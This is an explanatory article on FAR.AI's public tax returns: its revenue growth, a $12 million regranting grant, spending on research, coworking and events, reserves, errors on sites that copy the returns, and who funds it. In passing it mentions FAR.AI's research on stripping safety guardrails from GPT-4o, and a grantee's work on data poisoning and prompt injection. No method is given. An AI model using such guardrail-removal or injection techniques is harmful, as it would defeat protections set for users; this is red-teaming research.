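# FAR.AI's Form 990 tax returns: income, spending and funders

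## FAR.AI's tax returns and where to find them

FAR.AI is a California nonprofit that does research on the safety of advanced artificial intelligence (AI), runs a coworking space in Berkeley and holds workshops for researchers. Its legal name is FAR AI, Inc., and its chief executive is Adam Gleave. Like most larger tax-exempt organisations in the United States, it files a yearly public return, Form 990, with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). Three returns are public so far, for 2022, 2023 and 2024. Reported revenue rose from about $1.5 million in 2022 to $24.3 million in 2024. The returns are the main evidence of how FAR.AI grew, what it spends and who funds it, because its transparency page offers no other accounts.

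### From the Fund for Alignment Research to FAR.AI

FAR.AI began as the Fund for Alignment Research, which Gleave and colleagues announced on 6 July 2022 in *Introducing the Fund for Alignment Research (We're hiring!)*. Four AI safety researchers, Ethan Perez, Gleave, Scott Emmons and Claudia Shi, led it then. They had noticed that academic and independent researchers often wanted more collaborators but had no institution through which to hire them. The Fund would employ engineers and communications specialists to work on those researchers' projects. According to the post, this was free at first, but the Fund planned to charge heavy users at cost later.

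Before FAR.AI's launch, Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until 2025) recommended a grant of $425,800 for salaries and equipment on language-model projects under Perez, apparently in October 2021. It later made a second grant of $463,693 over 18 months.

According to its transparency page, *We are committed to transparency*, FAR.AI incorporated in October 2022. Its current home page, *FAR.AI is an AI security research and adoption non-profit*, names Gleave and Karl Berzins as co-founders. Of the two, only Gleave was among the four leaders in July 2022, so profiles that disagree about the founders may each be based on something FAR.AI published.

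By December 2023, FAR.AI had replaced its original idea of a lending pool of engineers with three lines of work, described in *What's New at FAR.AI*. Its own research team had produced 13 papers. FAR.Labs, the Berkeley coworking space it opened in March 2023, had about 40 members. FAR.AI also ran events, including an Alignment Workshop in New Orleans for about 140 machine learning researchers. It had 12 staff in total.

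### What is in a Form 990

Form 990 has the same layout for every charity that files it. The first page of Players Philanthropy Fund's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024, for example, has the form's full title and the words "Open to Public Inspection". An officer of the charity declares under penalties of perjury that the return is true, correct and complete, but nobody signs such a declaration for the websites that copy returns. The declaration appears in the signature block of, for instance, Partnership on AI's *Form 990 (2024)* (2026).

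The table lists the most useful parts and schedules and the questions each one answers. The 2024 line items here come from Siviq, a website that reproduces FAR.AI's return field by field. The PDF that FAR.AI posts is the authoritative version.

| Part or schedule | Question it answers | FAR.AI's 2024 return |
|---|---|---|
| Part I | How did the year go overall? | Revenue, expenses and net assets, beside the figures for 2023 |
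| Part III | What did the charity do, and what did each program cost? | Research, the coworking hub, and events |
| Part VIII | Where did income come from? | Contributions, earned revenue and investment income |
| Part IX | What did the money buy? | Each type of cost, split between programs, management and fundraising |
| Part X | What did the charity own and owe? | Balances at the start and end of the year, with donor-restricted net assets on their own line |
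| Schedule A | Does it draw enough public support to count as a public charity? | A tick in the box for charities in their first five years, and no meaningful percentage yet |
| Schedule B | Who gave the large gifts? | "RESTRICTED" in place of each name and amount |
| Schedule D | What lies behind the balance sheet totals? | Equipment, other liabilities, and a comparison with audited figures |
| Schedule F | What did it do abroad? | Grant money for one organisation in Europe |
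| Schedule O | What did not fit elsewhere? | A fourth program, research grantmaking, and how the board sets pay |

Part III has room for only three programs, so FAR.AI describes its grantmaking program in Schedule O. Pay for the best-paid staff is in Part VII, with more detail in Schedule J.

FAR.AI uses accrual accounting in its returns, so it records income when it becomes entitled to the money and costs when it incurs them, even if the cash changes hands in a different year. At the end of 2024, it was still owed $3.08 million.

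The return is less clear about whether FAR.AI's accounts were audited. In one answer, FAR.AI says it did not obtain separate audited financial statements. In another, it says an independent accountant audited its accounts on a consolidated basis (together with any related organizations). Schedule D lists audited totals identical to those in the return. Donors who care about an audit can ask FAR.AI for the statements.

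### How to find the returns

1. Open Nonprofit Explorer, a free database that the news organisation ProPublica runs, and search for 92-0692207. This is FAR.AI's Employer Identification Number, the tax number that the IRS gives each organisation.
2. Pick a year and open the full return. ProPublica warns that its data may not reflect an amended return, and that two download links for one year may point to a resubmission or an amendment. Where there are two, open both.
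3. Open the PDF for the same year on FAR.AI's transparency page and compare total revenue, total expenses and year-end net assets.
4. Compare each return with the next one. Part I repeats the previous year's totals, so the 2024 return is also a check on any copy of the 2023 figures.

FAR.AI's tax ID number is a more reliable way to find its returns than its name or address. Longterm Wiki's *Far Ai Inc*, which keeps a copy of ProPublica's page from March 2026, wrongly expands the name as "Foundation for Alignment Research". The returns list a San Diego address, although FAR.Labs is in Berkeley, and FAR.AI reported a change of address in 2024.

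The transparency page also has FAR.AI's Form 1023, the application for tax-exempt status. Young organisations project their revenue and expenses for their first years on this form, so a reader can compare the founders' expectations with the actual results. The form is also a good place to check FAR.AI's legal history when a database gives an odd date.

### What each return covers

The returns for 2023 and 2024 each cover a full calendar year. The 2022 return covers only the period from incorporation in October through December, so its $1.5 million of revenue is not a full year's income, and the return leaves out most of the activity of the Fund for Alignment Research.

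For most of 2022 the Fund had a fiscal sponsor, Players Philanthropy Fund. A fiscal sponsor is an existing charity that receives and spends money for a project with no tax-exempt status of its own. Fiscal Sponsor Directory's *Players Philanthropy Fund* lists inclusion in the sponsor's own Form 990 and yearly audit among the sponsor's services to projects. It also lists two forms of sponsorship: a direct project, which is legally part of the sponsor, and a preapproved grant relationship, in which the project is a separate body and the sponsor passes donations on to it as grants. FAR.AI does not specify on its transparency page which form it had.

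Either way, the early money is in the sponsor's return, combined with much larger sums. Intellispect, another site that republishes tax data, lists Players Philanthropy Fund's 2022 revenue as $44.3 million and its expenses as $31.3 million. Readers can't tell from those totals what one small project raised or spent.

Kindora's *FAR AI INC*, a profile for fundraisers, lists two grants totaling $787,000 from Players Philanthropy Fund to FAR.AI. Part of this is probably the balance the project had left when it became independent. If so, FAR.AI recorded some earlier donations to the project as new revenue.

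FAR.AI later became a fiscal sponsor itself. It hosted the Safe AI Forum until that group had its own tax-exempt status and could leave, as FAR.AI describes in *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI*. The 2024 return lists a "Fiscally Sponsored Project Director" among the best-paid staff. So FAR.AI's returns, like those of its former sponsor, may include the finances of a project that is now independent.

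### When the 2025 return is due

A charity whose year ends in December must file by mid-May, but it can get a six-month extension by requesting one, and many do. The *Form 990 (2024)* (2025) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, another AI safety nonprofit, is dated 7 November 2025. The extended deadline for 2025 returns was 16 November 2026.

FAR.AI's transparency page listed no 2025 return in late August 2026, and no copy had appeared online by early December. FAR.AI may still have filed on time, because returns take time to pass from the IRS to the public databases. The delay varies. ProPublica's page *Farm Arts Collective Inc*, for example, already shows figures from that small arts charity's December 2025 filing. Nonprofit Explorer will send an email when new data for FAR.AI arrives. Writing to FAR.AI may be quicker, because US law requires a charity to provide its three latest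 returns and its exemption application to anyone who asks.

### How copies go wrong

Most people see these figures on websites that copy them from IRS data, and FAR.AI's entries on those sites contain several of the problems that copying can introduce.

ProPublica's page lists FAR.AI as "Tax-exempt since Nov. 2020", two years before it existed as a company. The directory 501c3lookup, on its page *FAR AI INC*, gives November 2020 as the "ruling date", the date on which the IRS recognised the exemption, and Holdings' *Far Ai Inc* gives the same month. All three most likely took the date from one faulty IRS record, so their agreement is weak evidence that it is correct. 501c3lookup then builds on the error by stating that FAR.AI was "established in November 2020" and has a November fiscal year, although its own data field puts the year end in December.

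Other errors are easier to spot because the number is impossible. Kindora lists FAR.AI's "program expense ratio" for 2023 as 7713%. The ratio is the share of spending that goes to programs, so it cannot exceed 100%, and the figure is probably 77.13% with the decimal point missing. On the same page, a line refers to $5.4 million from eight funders, but the table below it lists ten funders, the first of which gave $14.6 million. Lucidodata's *FAR AI INC* lists FAR.AI's 2023 spending as $0, but the prior-year column of the 2024 return shows $2.8 million.

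Siviq's version of Schedule D lists FAR.AI as owing $331,626 in "Federal income taxes", which is the error most likely to worry a donor. A tax-exempt charity would not normally owe anything like that. The data has three labels (federal income taxes, right-of-use liability, security deposits) but only two amounts, $331,626 and $45,057. The income tax row is preprinted on the form, and FAR.AI seems to have left it blank. Siviq's page then matched the first amount to the first label. If both amounts are moved down a row, the $331,626 is a right-of-use liability, meaning future rent that FAR.AI owes under a lease, and the $45,057 is security deposits, which a coworking space might well hold for its members. A note in the same schedule that FAR.AI knows of no significant uncertain tax positions fits this reading. The PDF should show which label each amount belongs to.

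Siviq's table of expenses has a similar error. Its row for "Other Expenses" shows $428,083 for programs but a total of only $350. The raw data further down the page lists two items, $433,422 for meals and catering and $350 for prizes, which the table has merged into one row. With both items restored, the column adds up to the total expenses in the return.

Some copies give the right number with the wrong description. Grantable's *Far Ai Inc* lists four grants worth $15.4 million as made by FAR.AI in 2025, but FAR.AI received them. The date doesn't mean that FAR.AI's 2025 return is out, because the list comes from returns that funders file. Impala's *FAR AI INC* gives an "operating budget" of $7.1 million for 2024, while the return shows $8.6 million of expenses. The difference matches the $1.46 million that FAR.AI gave away in grants. Charity Navigator's *FAR AI, Inc* has no rating because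 the site lacks the public data it needs to calculate one, so the missing rating is not a judgement on the charity.

Schedule A of the 2024 return, as Siviq reproduces it, has $23,883,719 on the line for gifts and grants. Contributions and earned revenue in Part I add up to $23,683,719, which is $200,000 less and differs by a single digit. For 2023, the two figures match exactly. Since the schedule's own totals include the higher figure, the error, if it is one, probably happened when someone prepared the return rather than when Siviq copied it.

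## Measuring growth: revenue, surplus and reserves

FAR.AI's reported revenue tripled in 2024, but about half of that year's revenue was probably a single grant for FAR.AI to pass on to other researchers. Its spending also tripled, and is the better measure of how much the organisation grew.

| | 2022 (from October) | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributions | $1,507,686, possibly with some earned revenue | $7,648,387 | $23,254,628 |
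| Earned revenue | See above | $339,412 | $429,091 |
| Investment income | $0 | $86,470 | $610,046 |
| Total revenue | $1,507,686 | $8,076,314 | $24,293,765 |
| Expenses | About $14,000 | $2,800,898 | $8,602,996 |
| Surplus | About $1.49 million | $5,275,416 | $15,690,769 |
| Net assets at year end | About $1.49 million | $6,769,098 | $22,459,867 |
| of which donor-restricted | See the 2023 return | $1,425,952 | $14,797,659 |
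| of which unrestricted | See the 2023 return | $5,343,146 | $7,662,208 |

The 2023 total includes $2,045 of other revenue. The 2022 column comes from copies of later returns and of IRS data, so it is worth checking against the PDF of the 2022 return. The 2022 revenue figure is the same on 501c3lookup and in Siviq's copy of the 2024 return, which repeats receipts from earlier years.

Neither site lists expenses for 2022, but they can be estimated in two ways. Subtracting the 2023 surplus from net assets at the end of 2023 gives net assets of $1,493,682 at the end of 2022. 501c3lookup lists total assets of $1,493,634 on that date. Either figure implies that FAR.AI spent only about $14,000 in its short first period. Growth rates that start from 2022 mean very little, so 2023 is the first usable base year.

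### The $12 million grant for regranting

Total revenue rose by $16.2 million in 2024, or 201%, and contributions made up $15.6 million of the increase. The largest known cause is a Coefficient Giving grant for regranting, which means passing the money on to other researchers or organisations. Coefficient Giving recommended $12 million in June 2024 to support FAR.AI's grantmaking in technical AI safety, according to Longterm Wiki's *FAR AI — AI Safety Regranting*. FAR.AI confirms on its *Grantmaking* page that this money funds the program.

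A charity that regrants money cannot always count it as revenue. If the donor names the final recipient and the charity only forwards the money, accounting rules treat the charity as the donor's agent. FAR.AI appears to choose the recipients itself, from researchers nominated by experts, so it could probably record the grant as its own revenue.

Taking the grant out gives a rough measure of growth in FAR.AI's other income:

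- 2024 revenue without the grant: $24,293,765 − $12,000,000 = $12,293,765
- Growth from 2023: $12,293,765 ÷ $8,076,314 = 1.52, or an increase of 52%

This assumes that FAR.AI booked all $12 million in 2024. Each $1 million booked in a later year instead would raise the adjusted growth rate by about 12 percentage points. The public copy of the return does not name donors, so the assumption has to be tested indirectly.

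The best test is donor-restricted net assets, the money held at year end that donors limited to a stated purpose or period. These rose by $13.37 million in 2024. If FAR.AI booked the full $12 million and paid that year's $1.46 million of grants from it, $10.54 million would have been left at the end of December. Other restricted gifts would make up the remaining $4.26 million of the balance.

It is hard to explain the increase without the regranting money. Coefficient Giving made at least three other awards (grants as a funder announces them) to FAR.AI between April and July 2024:

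- $2.16 million over three years for general support, a figure that Good Ventures' *FAR.AI — General Support (2024)* describes as updated in July 2025
- $1.8 million over two years for events and outreach, in Open Philanthropy's *FAR AI — AI Field Building*
- $2.4 million for research projects, as Open Philanthropy first announced it.

Even if FAR.AI had booked all three as restricted and spent none of the money, they would account for $6.36 million, less than half of the increase.

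Funders' tax records provide a second test. The payments that Grantable lists under 2024 add up to about $8.2 million, far below the $23.25 million of contributions that FAR.AI reported. Under 2025, Grantable lists another $14.4 million from National Philanthropic Trust, a charity that manages donor-advised funds (accounts from which donors recommend grants), which brings the total to $22.6 million. The year labels may follow each payer's financial year, so FAR.AI could have received the $14.4 million in 2024, and it may have included the $12 million. The record gives the payment's purpose only as "public, societal benefit".

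FAR.AI's cash balances are also consistent with this. Savings and short-term investments rose from $7.2 million to $19.4 million during the year, and investment income was $610,046, seven times the 2023 figure. That would have been an 8.5% return on the opening balance alone, well above what savings accounts paid in 2024, so much of the new money probably arrived well before December. FAR.AI could still have booked part of the grant in another year, but 52% is a more sensible estimate than 201%.

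### How multi-year grants make revenue jump

A charity that uses accrual accounting, as FAR.AI does, sometimes books several years of a grant at once, depending on whether the grant is conditional.

The accounting firm Forvis Mazars sets out the test in Forvis Mazars' *Contributions & Grants Revisited* (2025). A grant is conditional only if the agreement has both of these:

- a barrier that the recipient must overcome, such as a measurable target, a matching requirement or tight limits on how it does the work
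- a right for the donor to take the money back, or to stop paying, if the recipient does not overcome it.

A target that the recipient need only make its best efforts to reach may not count as a barrier.

If the grant is unconditional, the recipient books all of it when the funder makes the promise. The IRS instructions for Form 990 refer to the grant's present value, which is slightly less than the amount promised because money due later is worth less today. The recipient adds the difference to its contributions over the following years. If the grant is conditional, the recipient books it only once it has met the conditions, as PwC explains in its accounting guidance.

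A donor restriction limits what the charity can use the money for, or when, but does not delay when the charity records the revenue. Restricted money appears on the donor-restricted line of the balance sheet. Even a grant for general support can be restricted for a time if the donor intends part of it for later years. The public descriptions of the $12 million grant give a purpose but mention no targets, which suggests that it was restricted and unconditional, though only the grant agreement could confirm this.

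Suppose a charity spends $1 million every year and receives an unconditional grant of $3 million over three years. If we ignore the present-value discount, it reports $3 million of revenue in the first year and nothing in the next two. It has a surplus of $2 million in the first year and a deficit of $1 million in each of the next two, although its work has not changed. If $1 million of the grant instead depends on meeting a milestone each year, and the charity meets all three, it reports $1 million of revenue and breaks even every year.

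FAR.AI may see the same pattern with its regranting money. On the assumption above, it had about $10.5 million left to give away after 2024. As it makes those grants, it will record expenses with no new revenue to match them, so it could report a deficit even while spending the money as the donor asked.

The accounting method also affects comparisons between charities. The IRS's *Exempt organizations annual reporting requirements* explains that a charity using cash accounting may report only what it receives each year from a three-year pledge. Two charities with identical grants can therefore report very different revenue. Part XII of the return shows which method a charity uses.

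A funder's announcement is an even weaker guide to revenue, because awards can change afterwards. Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Alignment Research Projects (July 2024)* describes what appears to be the $2.4 million award as funding for research projects that Ethan Perez mentors, but gives the amount as $680,000 after an update in September 2025. If FAR.AI booked the original amount in 2024, that year's revenue includes $1.72 million that it will probably never receive. Under the IRS instructions for losses on old pledges, the correction should appear in the 2025 return under "Other changes in net assets or fund balances" in Part XI, with an explanation in Schedule O, and should not reduce contributions.

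### Why spending is a better measure of size

Spending follows activity more closely than revenue does, because accrual accounting puts most costs in the year when the work happens.

FAR.AI's expenses rose by 207% in 2024, including the grants it paid out, which were $45,000 in 2023 and $1.46 million in 2024. Without those grants, spending on its own operations rose by 159%, from about $2.76 million to $7.14 million.

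That is much faster than the 52% growth in adjusted revenue. FAR.AI raised nearly three times what it spent in 2023, so it could expand a great deal without raising more.

Another reason to leave out grants paid is that the rule for unconditional grants applies to the giver as well as the recipient. PKF O'Connor Davies' *Conditional Versus Unconditional Multi Year Grants* (2026) explains that a foundation must record the full expense of an unconditional multi-year grant in the period when it commits the money. If FAR.AI starts promising researchers several years of funding at a time, its total expenses could jump in the same way as its revenue. This does not seem to have affected 2024, because FAR.AI's balance sheet for that year has no grants payable.

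### How long FAR.AI's reserves would last

Reserves are often expressed as the number of months a charity could keep spending at its current rate with no new income. The calculation should use net assets without donor restrictions:

$7,662,208 ÷ $8,602,996 × 12 = 10.7 months

FAR.AI had about 11 months of reserves at the end of 2024. Using total net assets would give 31 months, which is misleading because donors had restricted about two thirds of that money. FAR.AI could not, for example, pay its rent with money given for regranting.

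The same calculation for the end of 2023 gives 23 months of unrestricted reserves, or 29 months with total net assets. In 2024, the unrestricted figure halved, while the figure based on total net assets rose slightly. Unrestricted net assets grew by 43% while spending tripled, and only $2.32 million of the year's $15.69 million surplus was unrestricted.

The 11-month figure is a cautious one. Some restricted grants pay for FAR.AI's ordinary work, such as its events, and would continue to do so if new donations stopped. If $10.54 million of the restricted money was for regranting, the other $4.26 million was available for work of this kind. Adding it to unrestricted net assets, and leaving grants out of spending, gives about 20 months:

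($7,662,208 + $4,257,659) ÷ $7,142,996 × 12 = 20.0 months

This is closer to an upper limit, because each restricted grant covers only certain costs and some of the money may have been for the Safe AI Forum, which has since left.

The unrestricted net assets behind the 11-month figure also include equipment and intangible assets that FAR.AI can't easily spend, but these came to only $118,783, less than a week of spending. These net assets may also include money that the board has set aside for a particular use, because they exclude only money restricted by donors. Donors can ask whether the board has done this.

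Faster spending would make a larger difference. In *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), FAR.AI announced plans to expand its research team from 15 people to more than 30 within a year. If total spending rose 50% from its 2024 level, the same unrestricted reserves would last about seven months.

### What could distort the 2025 return

The return for 2025 may show an even larger jump. In September 2025 Coefficient Giving recommended $28,675,000 to FAR.AI over three years, or about $9.6 million a year if spread evenly, according to Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Safety Research and Field-building*. If the grant is unconditional and FAR.AI booked it all that month, 2025 revenue from this grant alone would exceed FAR.AI's total revenue for 2024. Revenue could then fall sharply in 2026 and 2027 while the research team is still growing.

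Revenue would arrive in stages if the grant has conditions, and possibly also if the money comes through a donor-advised fund. Forvis Mazars warn that a donor's pledge from such a fund is only an intention to give, because the sponsoring charity legally controls the money. A recipient should not book the pledge as an unconditional promise.

Comparing donor-restricted net assets with the amounts FAR.AI is still owed shows how much of a jump comes from money promised for later years. The form has a line for pledges and grants receivable, but FAR.AI left it empty in 2024 and put the $3.08 million it was owed under accounts receivable, which the IRS instructions reserve for sales of goods and services. FAR.AI began the year with $211,253 on that line and earned only $429,091 during the year, so at least $2.4 million of the balance must have come from elsewhere, most likely unpaid grants. Unpaid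 grants could appear on either line in the 2025 return, so both are worth checking.

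## Measuring spending: research, coworking, events and grants

FAR.AI spent $8.6 million in 2024, about a third of it on its own research. Events were the next largest expense, followed by grants to other researchers, then the coworking space, FAR.Labs. The figures in the table come from Siviq's copy of the 2024 return.

| | 2024 spending | Share | What it paid for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | $2,956,925 | 34% | 12 papers, tests of AI systems, support for outside researchers |
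| FAR.Labs | $1,142,509 | 13% | A Berkeley workspace for 40 to 50 members, weekly seminars, residencies |
| Events | $1,957,949 | 23% | Alignment Workshops in Vienna and the Bay Area, smaller meetings |
| Grants to others | $1,460,000 | 17% | Research at one European organisation |
| Management | $1,085,613 | 13% | Administration, including most legal and accounting fees |
| Fundraising | $0 | 0% | Nothing recorded |
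| Total | $8,602,996 | 100% | |

Spending on the four programs totals $7,517,383, which equals the program service expenses in Part IX. Excluding grants, research was 41% of spending, events 27%, FAR.Labs 16% and management 15%.

The same split for 2023 has to come from Part III of that year's return, because the 2024 return breaks down 2023 spending only by type of cost. Kindora's program expense ratio gives a rough estimate of total program spending. If the correct figure is 77.13%, FAR.AI spent about $2.16 million on programs in 2023 and $640,000 on everything else. Program spending would then have grown about three and a half times in 2024, while management costs rose by about 70%.

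### What the research and events money bought

FAR.AI released 12 papers in 2024, compared with 13 between its launch in July 2022 and December 2023. *FAR.AI 2024 Year in Review* (2024) highlights a method for removing the safety guardrails from OpenAI's GPT-4o model, a study of whether larger language models resist attacks better, and attempts to defend Go-playing AIs against a known weakness.

Dividing research spending by 12 gives about $246,000 per paper, but this is a poor measure of what a paper costs. The same budget also paid for red-teaming (attacking AI systems to find their flaws), work with government AI security initiatives, and mentoring and operational support for researchers elsewhere. Some of the year's work will have led to papers in 2025.

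The events total is harder to interpret. FAR.AI describes the Vienna and Bay Area workshops as its largest up to then, but it also held smaller sessions for researchers, companies and policymakers. Open Philanthropy recommended a $166,500 grant for an earlier two-day alignment workshop. Two workshops at that price would make up only 17% of the 2024 total, but the grant may not have covered the full cost, and the 2024 workshops were probably bigger.

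Some of the rest probably belongs to the Safe AI Forum, which FAR.AI hosted as fiscal sponsor. The Forum organised two International Dialogues on AI Safety that year, which brought together scientists from China and the West. The return doesn't list the Forum as a separate program, and events is the category that fits its costs best. If they were included there, the $1.96 million overstates what FAR.AI spent on its own workshops.

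### The cost per FAR.Labs member

FAR.Labs is the easiest program to turn into a unit cost, because the return gives both its spending and its membership:

- With 50 members: $1,142,509 ÷ 50 = $22,850 per member
- With 40 members: $1,142,509 ÷ 40 = $28,563 per member

So each member's place cost about $23,000 to $29,000 for the year, or $1,900 to $2,400 a month. That covers a desk, meeting rooms, daily lunch and dinner, seminars and a residency program for new organisations.

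The calculation leaves out visitors, who according to *Programs* can stay free for up to four weeks. FAR.AI counted over 1,000 visitor-days in 2024, or about four extra people each working day. Including them would lower the range to about $21,000 to $26,000 per person.

A more important omission is the fees that members pay, which FAR.AI records as revenue and does not subtract from the program's cost. FAR.AI does not publish the amount, but its earned revenue from all sources was $429,091, so fees covered at most 38% of the program's cost. If all of that revenue came from members, the net cost would fall to between $14,000 and $18,000 per member.

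The gap between the coworking space's income and its costs is surprising, because *Announcing FAR Labs, an AI safety coworking space* (2023) described the space as running at cost or at a slight loss. Members were to cover the daily office costs, and grants were to pay for programs, visitors and workshops. Part of the gap is therefore deliberate, and a $1.7 million award over three years from Open Philanthropy helps to fill it. FAR.AI's own staff also work there, and an organisation does not record rent from itself as revenue. Even so, FAR.AI's rent for 2024 was $517,275, more than all its earned revenue. A donor considering a gift to FAR Labs could ask for its membership income and the share of the space that FAR.AI uses.

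### Spending by type of cost

Part IX divides the same $8.6 million by what FAR.AI bought.

| Type of cost | 2024 spending | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Staff pay, payroll taxes and benefits | $2,264,469 | 26% |
| Information technology | $1,925,821 | 22% |
| Grants | $1,460,000 | 17% |
| Other professional fees | $972,870 | 11% |
| Travel | $576,049 | 7% |
| Rent and related costs | $517,275 | 6% |
| Meals and catering | $433,422 | 5% |
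| Office expenses | $213,431 | 2% |
| Legal and accounting | $168,557 | 2% |
| Advertising, depreciation, insurance and prizes | $71,102 | 1% |

Most of the information technology bill was probably for research computing, meaning the processors needed to train and test AI models. FAR.AI charged all but $1,719 of the bill to programs. The bill also includes ordinary software, laptops and technical support, which the return does not list separately. If FAR.AI spent a generous $5,000 on office technology for each of 22 employees and 50 coworking members, that would total $360,000 and leave about $1.56 million for research computing. On that assumption, computing made up at least half of the research program's cost.

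FAR.AI seems to rent most of this computing power. *What's New at FAR.AI* mentions setting up a computing cluster, called flamingo, for FAR.AI's staff and partner organisations. But all the equipment on its balance sheet at the end of 2024 had cost only $134,544, far too little for a cluster that could explain a bill this large. Rented computing is easier to cut in a bad year than staff or a lease, so FAR.AI's budget may be more flexible than its size suggests. A research grant to FAR.AI may therefore pay for cloud services as much as for researchers.

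FAR.AI left the line for conferences and meetings at $0, so its workshop spending must be under travel, catering, professional fees and perhaps rent. The catering figure also includes the daily meals at FAR.Labs.

Professional fees are the least informative large item. When this line exceeds 10% of total expenses, the filer must list what it contains. FAR.AI lists only "program professional fees" and "admin professional fees", with the same amounts already given in Part IX.

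### Pay and headcount

FAR.AI paid its two executives, the chief executive and chief operating officer, a total of $428,808 in 2024, including benefits, or 5% of its total spending. Lucidodata's figures for the same two people in 2023 add up to $317,913, so their combined pay rose by 35%. According to the return, the board sets the chief executive's pay by comparison with similar nonprofits. Two of the board's three voting members are independent, and the secretary and treasurer are unpaid.

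FAR.AI reported 22 employees for 2024. This number counts everyone who was on the payroll at any point in the year, so it is not comparable with the 12 staff FAR.AI reported in December 2023. It also excludes independent contractors. Staff costs are a better guide to growth, and they rose 143%, from $932,868 to $2,264,469. Both the headcount and the staff costs include the director of the Safe AI Forum.

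### Who received the grants

Schedule F, which covers activities abroad, shows that the whole $1.46 million went by wire transfer to one organisation in Europe for "research studies". It does not name the organisation.

The most likely recipient is ETH Zurich, a Swiss university. *Grantmaking* names four researchers the program supports, and only Florian Tramèr of ETH Zurich works in Europe. The other three are at the University of Maryland and the University of California's Berkeley and Santa Barbara campuses. Tramèr's project covers four ways to attack AI models, including poisoned training data and prompt injection (hiding instructions in text that a model reads).

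But the match is not certain, because FAR.AI's list has no amounts or dates and may be incomplete. The return also uses the plural "subgrantees", which could be loose wording or could mean that the European organisation passed some of the money on.

FAR.AI reported no grants to US organisations for 2024, so under accrual accounting it had probably not yet made an unconditional commitment to any of the three American universities. If it did so in 2025, that year's return should name them in Schedule I, which lists US recipients of more than $5,000 and the amount each received.

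By the end of 2024, FAR.AI had paid out only 12% of its $12 million regranting award as grants. The award was only about six months old and FAR.AI had limited capacity to evaluate proposals, so the low figure isn't necessarily a bad sign. The pace of grants in 2025 and 2026 will be a fairer test.

### Why the program split is approximate

Many costs serve several purposes, and FAR.AI has to decide how to divide them. Siviq's copy of the return shows that FAR.AI charged 22.5% of each payroll cost (executive pay, other wages, payroll taxes and benefits) to management, along with 67.4% of both legal and accounting fees. These matching percentages suggest that FAR.AI applied a formula to each group of costs rather than tracking each item separately.

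Using a formula is normal, and FAR.AI may have based it on timesheets or staff estimates. But management's share of total spending depends heavily on the percentage chosen. Moving another 10% of staff costs ($226,000) from programs to management would raise that share from 12.6% to 15.3%.

Other choices also make the programs look larger or cheaper to run:

- FAR.AI charged only $244 of its rent to management, although its administrators presumably need desks too.
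- The grantmaking program cost exactly as much as the grants it paid, so the time that staff spent on choosing and monitoring grantees must be in another program or in management.

FAR.AI reported $0 in fundraising expenses, although its end-of-year newsletter asked readers for donations and for introductions to potential donors. The IRS counts the cost of seeking foundation grants as fundraising, so at least some staff time probably belonged on this line. The amount may have been small, since a few proposals to large funders can bring in a lot of money. But the $0 is not evidence that FAR.AI is more efficient than a charity that reports its fundraising costs in full.

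For these reasons, small differences between FAR.AI's program ratio and another charity's mean little. The totals by type of cost are more reliable, because most of them come directly from bills and payroll records.

### Earned revenue and the 10% cap

FAR.AI reported $429,091 on its return as a single item labelled "earned revenue". It could include coworking fees, payments for events and consulting for AI companies. FAR.AI classed all of it as related to its charitable purpose.

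The timing is also unclear. FAR.AI began 2024 with $417,279 of deferred revenue, meaning money it had received but not yet earned, and ended the year with none. If this money was prepaid fees, FAR.AI received nearly all of its 2024 earned revenue in cash the year before. It could also have been a conditional grant that a funder paid early.

The split matters because FAR.AI tests AI models whose developers may also pay it. In *We are committed to transparency*, FAR.AI promises to cap revenue from for-profit AI developers, including money from charities acting on their behalf, at 10% of its total annual revenue. Where practical, FAR.AI charges companies market rates to avoid subsidising them, and it keeps the right to publish non-confidential findings.

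Earned revenue was 4.2% of total revenue in 2023 and 1.8% in 2024, or 3.5% in 2024 without the $12 million award. FAR.AI's consulting income was therefore well below the cap in both years, even if all its earned revenue came from AI developers. But the return can't show whether FAR.AI kept to the policy as a whole, because a donation from a developer would appear under contributions. FAR.AI's supporters in 2025 included the AI Safety Fund, which is backed by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers. It is unclear from the policy whether such a grant counts towards the cap.

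The cap also moves with FAR.AI's grants. Ten percent of revenue was about $808,000 in 2023 and $2.43 million in 2024, so one large award can triple the amount that FAR.AI may accept from companies. A cap based on spending, or on average revenue over several years, would be steadier. FAR.AI has promised to disclose the share of its revenue that comes from consulting work with for-profit developers, but it has not yet published a figure on its transparency page.

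### Activity to look for in later returns

FAR.AI has expanded since the end of 2024, and most of the new costs should appear in the returns for 2025 and 2026.

The 2025 return should include spending on the San Diego Alignment Workshop, held that December. Gleave wrote in *AI in 2025* (2025) that the workshop drew over 300 people and was FAR.AI's largest yet. Costs at FAR.Labs may have changed less, because a job advertisement for a *Co-working Space Manager* still lists just over 40 members.

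Larger changes are likely in the 2026 return, because FAR.AI plans to expand its research team from 15 people to more than 30. Its two highest-paid research staff below executive level earned an average of about $143,000 in 2024, including benefits. Fifteen more people at that rate would cost $2.1 million a year, almost as much as FAR.AI's entire staff bill for 2024, and they would need more computing too. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* also describes plans for a technical governance team and fellowships for at least 20 people a year. The fellowships could appear as wages, fees or grants to individuals, depending on how FAR.AI pays the fellows.

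The plan included three Alignment Workshops a year instead of two. Nearly 200 people attended one in Seoul in July 2026, according to *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026). *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) describes a workshop on verifying claims about AI systems that FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, held in May for over 100 people.

Later that July, FAR.AI announced its first office outside the United States in *FAR.AI Establishes First International Office in Singapore* (2026). Schedule F has columns for the number of offices and employees in each region, which FAR.AI left blank in 2024. The 2026 return should include both numbers for the region that contains Singapore.

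Spending on events abroad may be harder to find. Schedule F is meant to cover a charity's programs in other countries as well as its foreign grants. In 2024, FAR.AI listed only the $1.46 million grant on the schedule, although it had held a workshop in Vienna and the Safe AI Forum had held a dialogue in Venice. If FAR.AI fills in the schedule the same way for 2026, the cost of the Seoul workshop will appear only as part of the events total in Part III.

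## Working out who funds FAR.AI

Coefficient Giving is FAR.AI's largest funder. Its 2024 awards add up to about 89% of the contributions FAR.AI reported that year. In 2023 it was a much smaller funder than the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which helps a few wealthy donors choose grants. FAR.AI's returns do not name either funder, so readers have to work out the shares from funders' announcements and other charities' tax records.

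### Why the returns do not name donors

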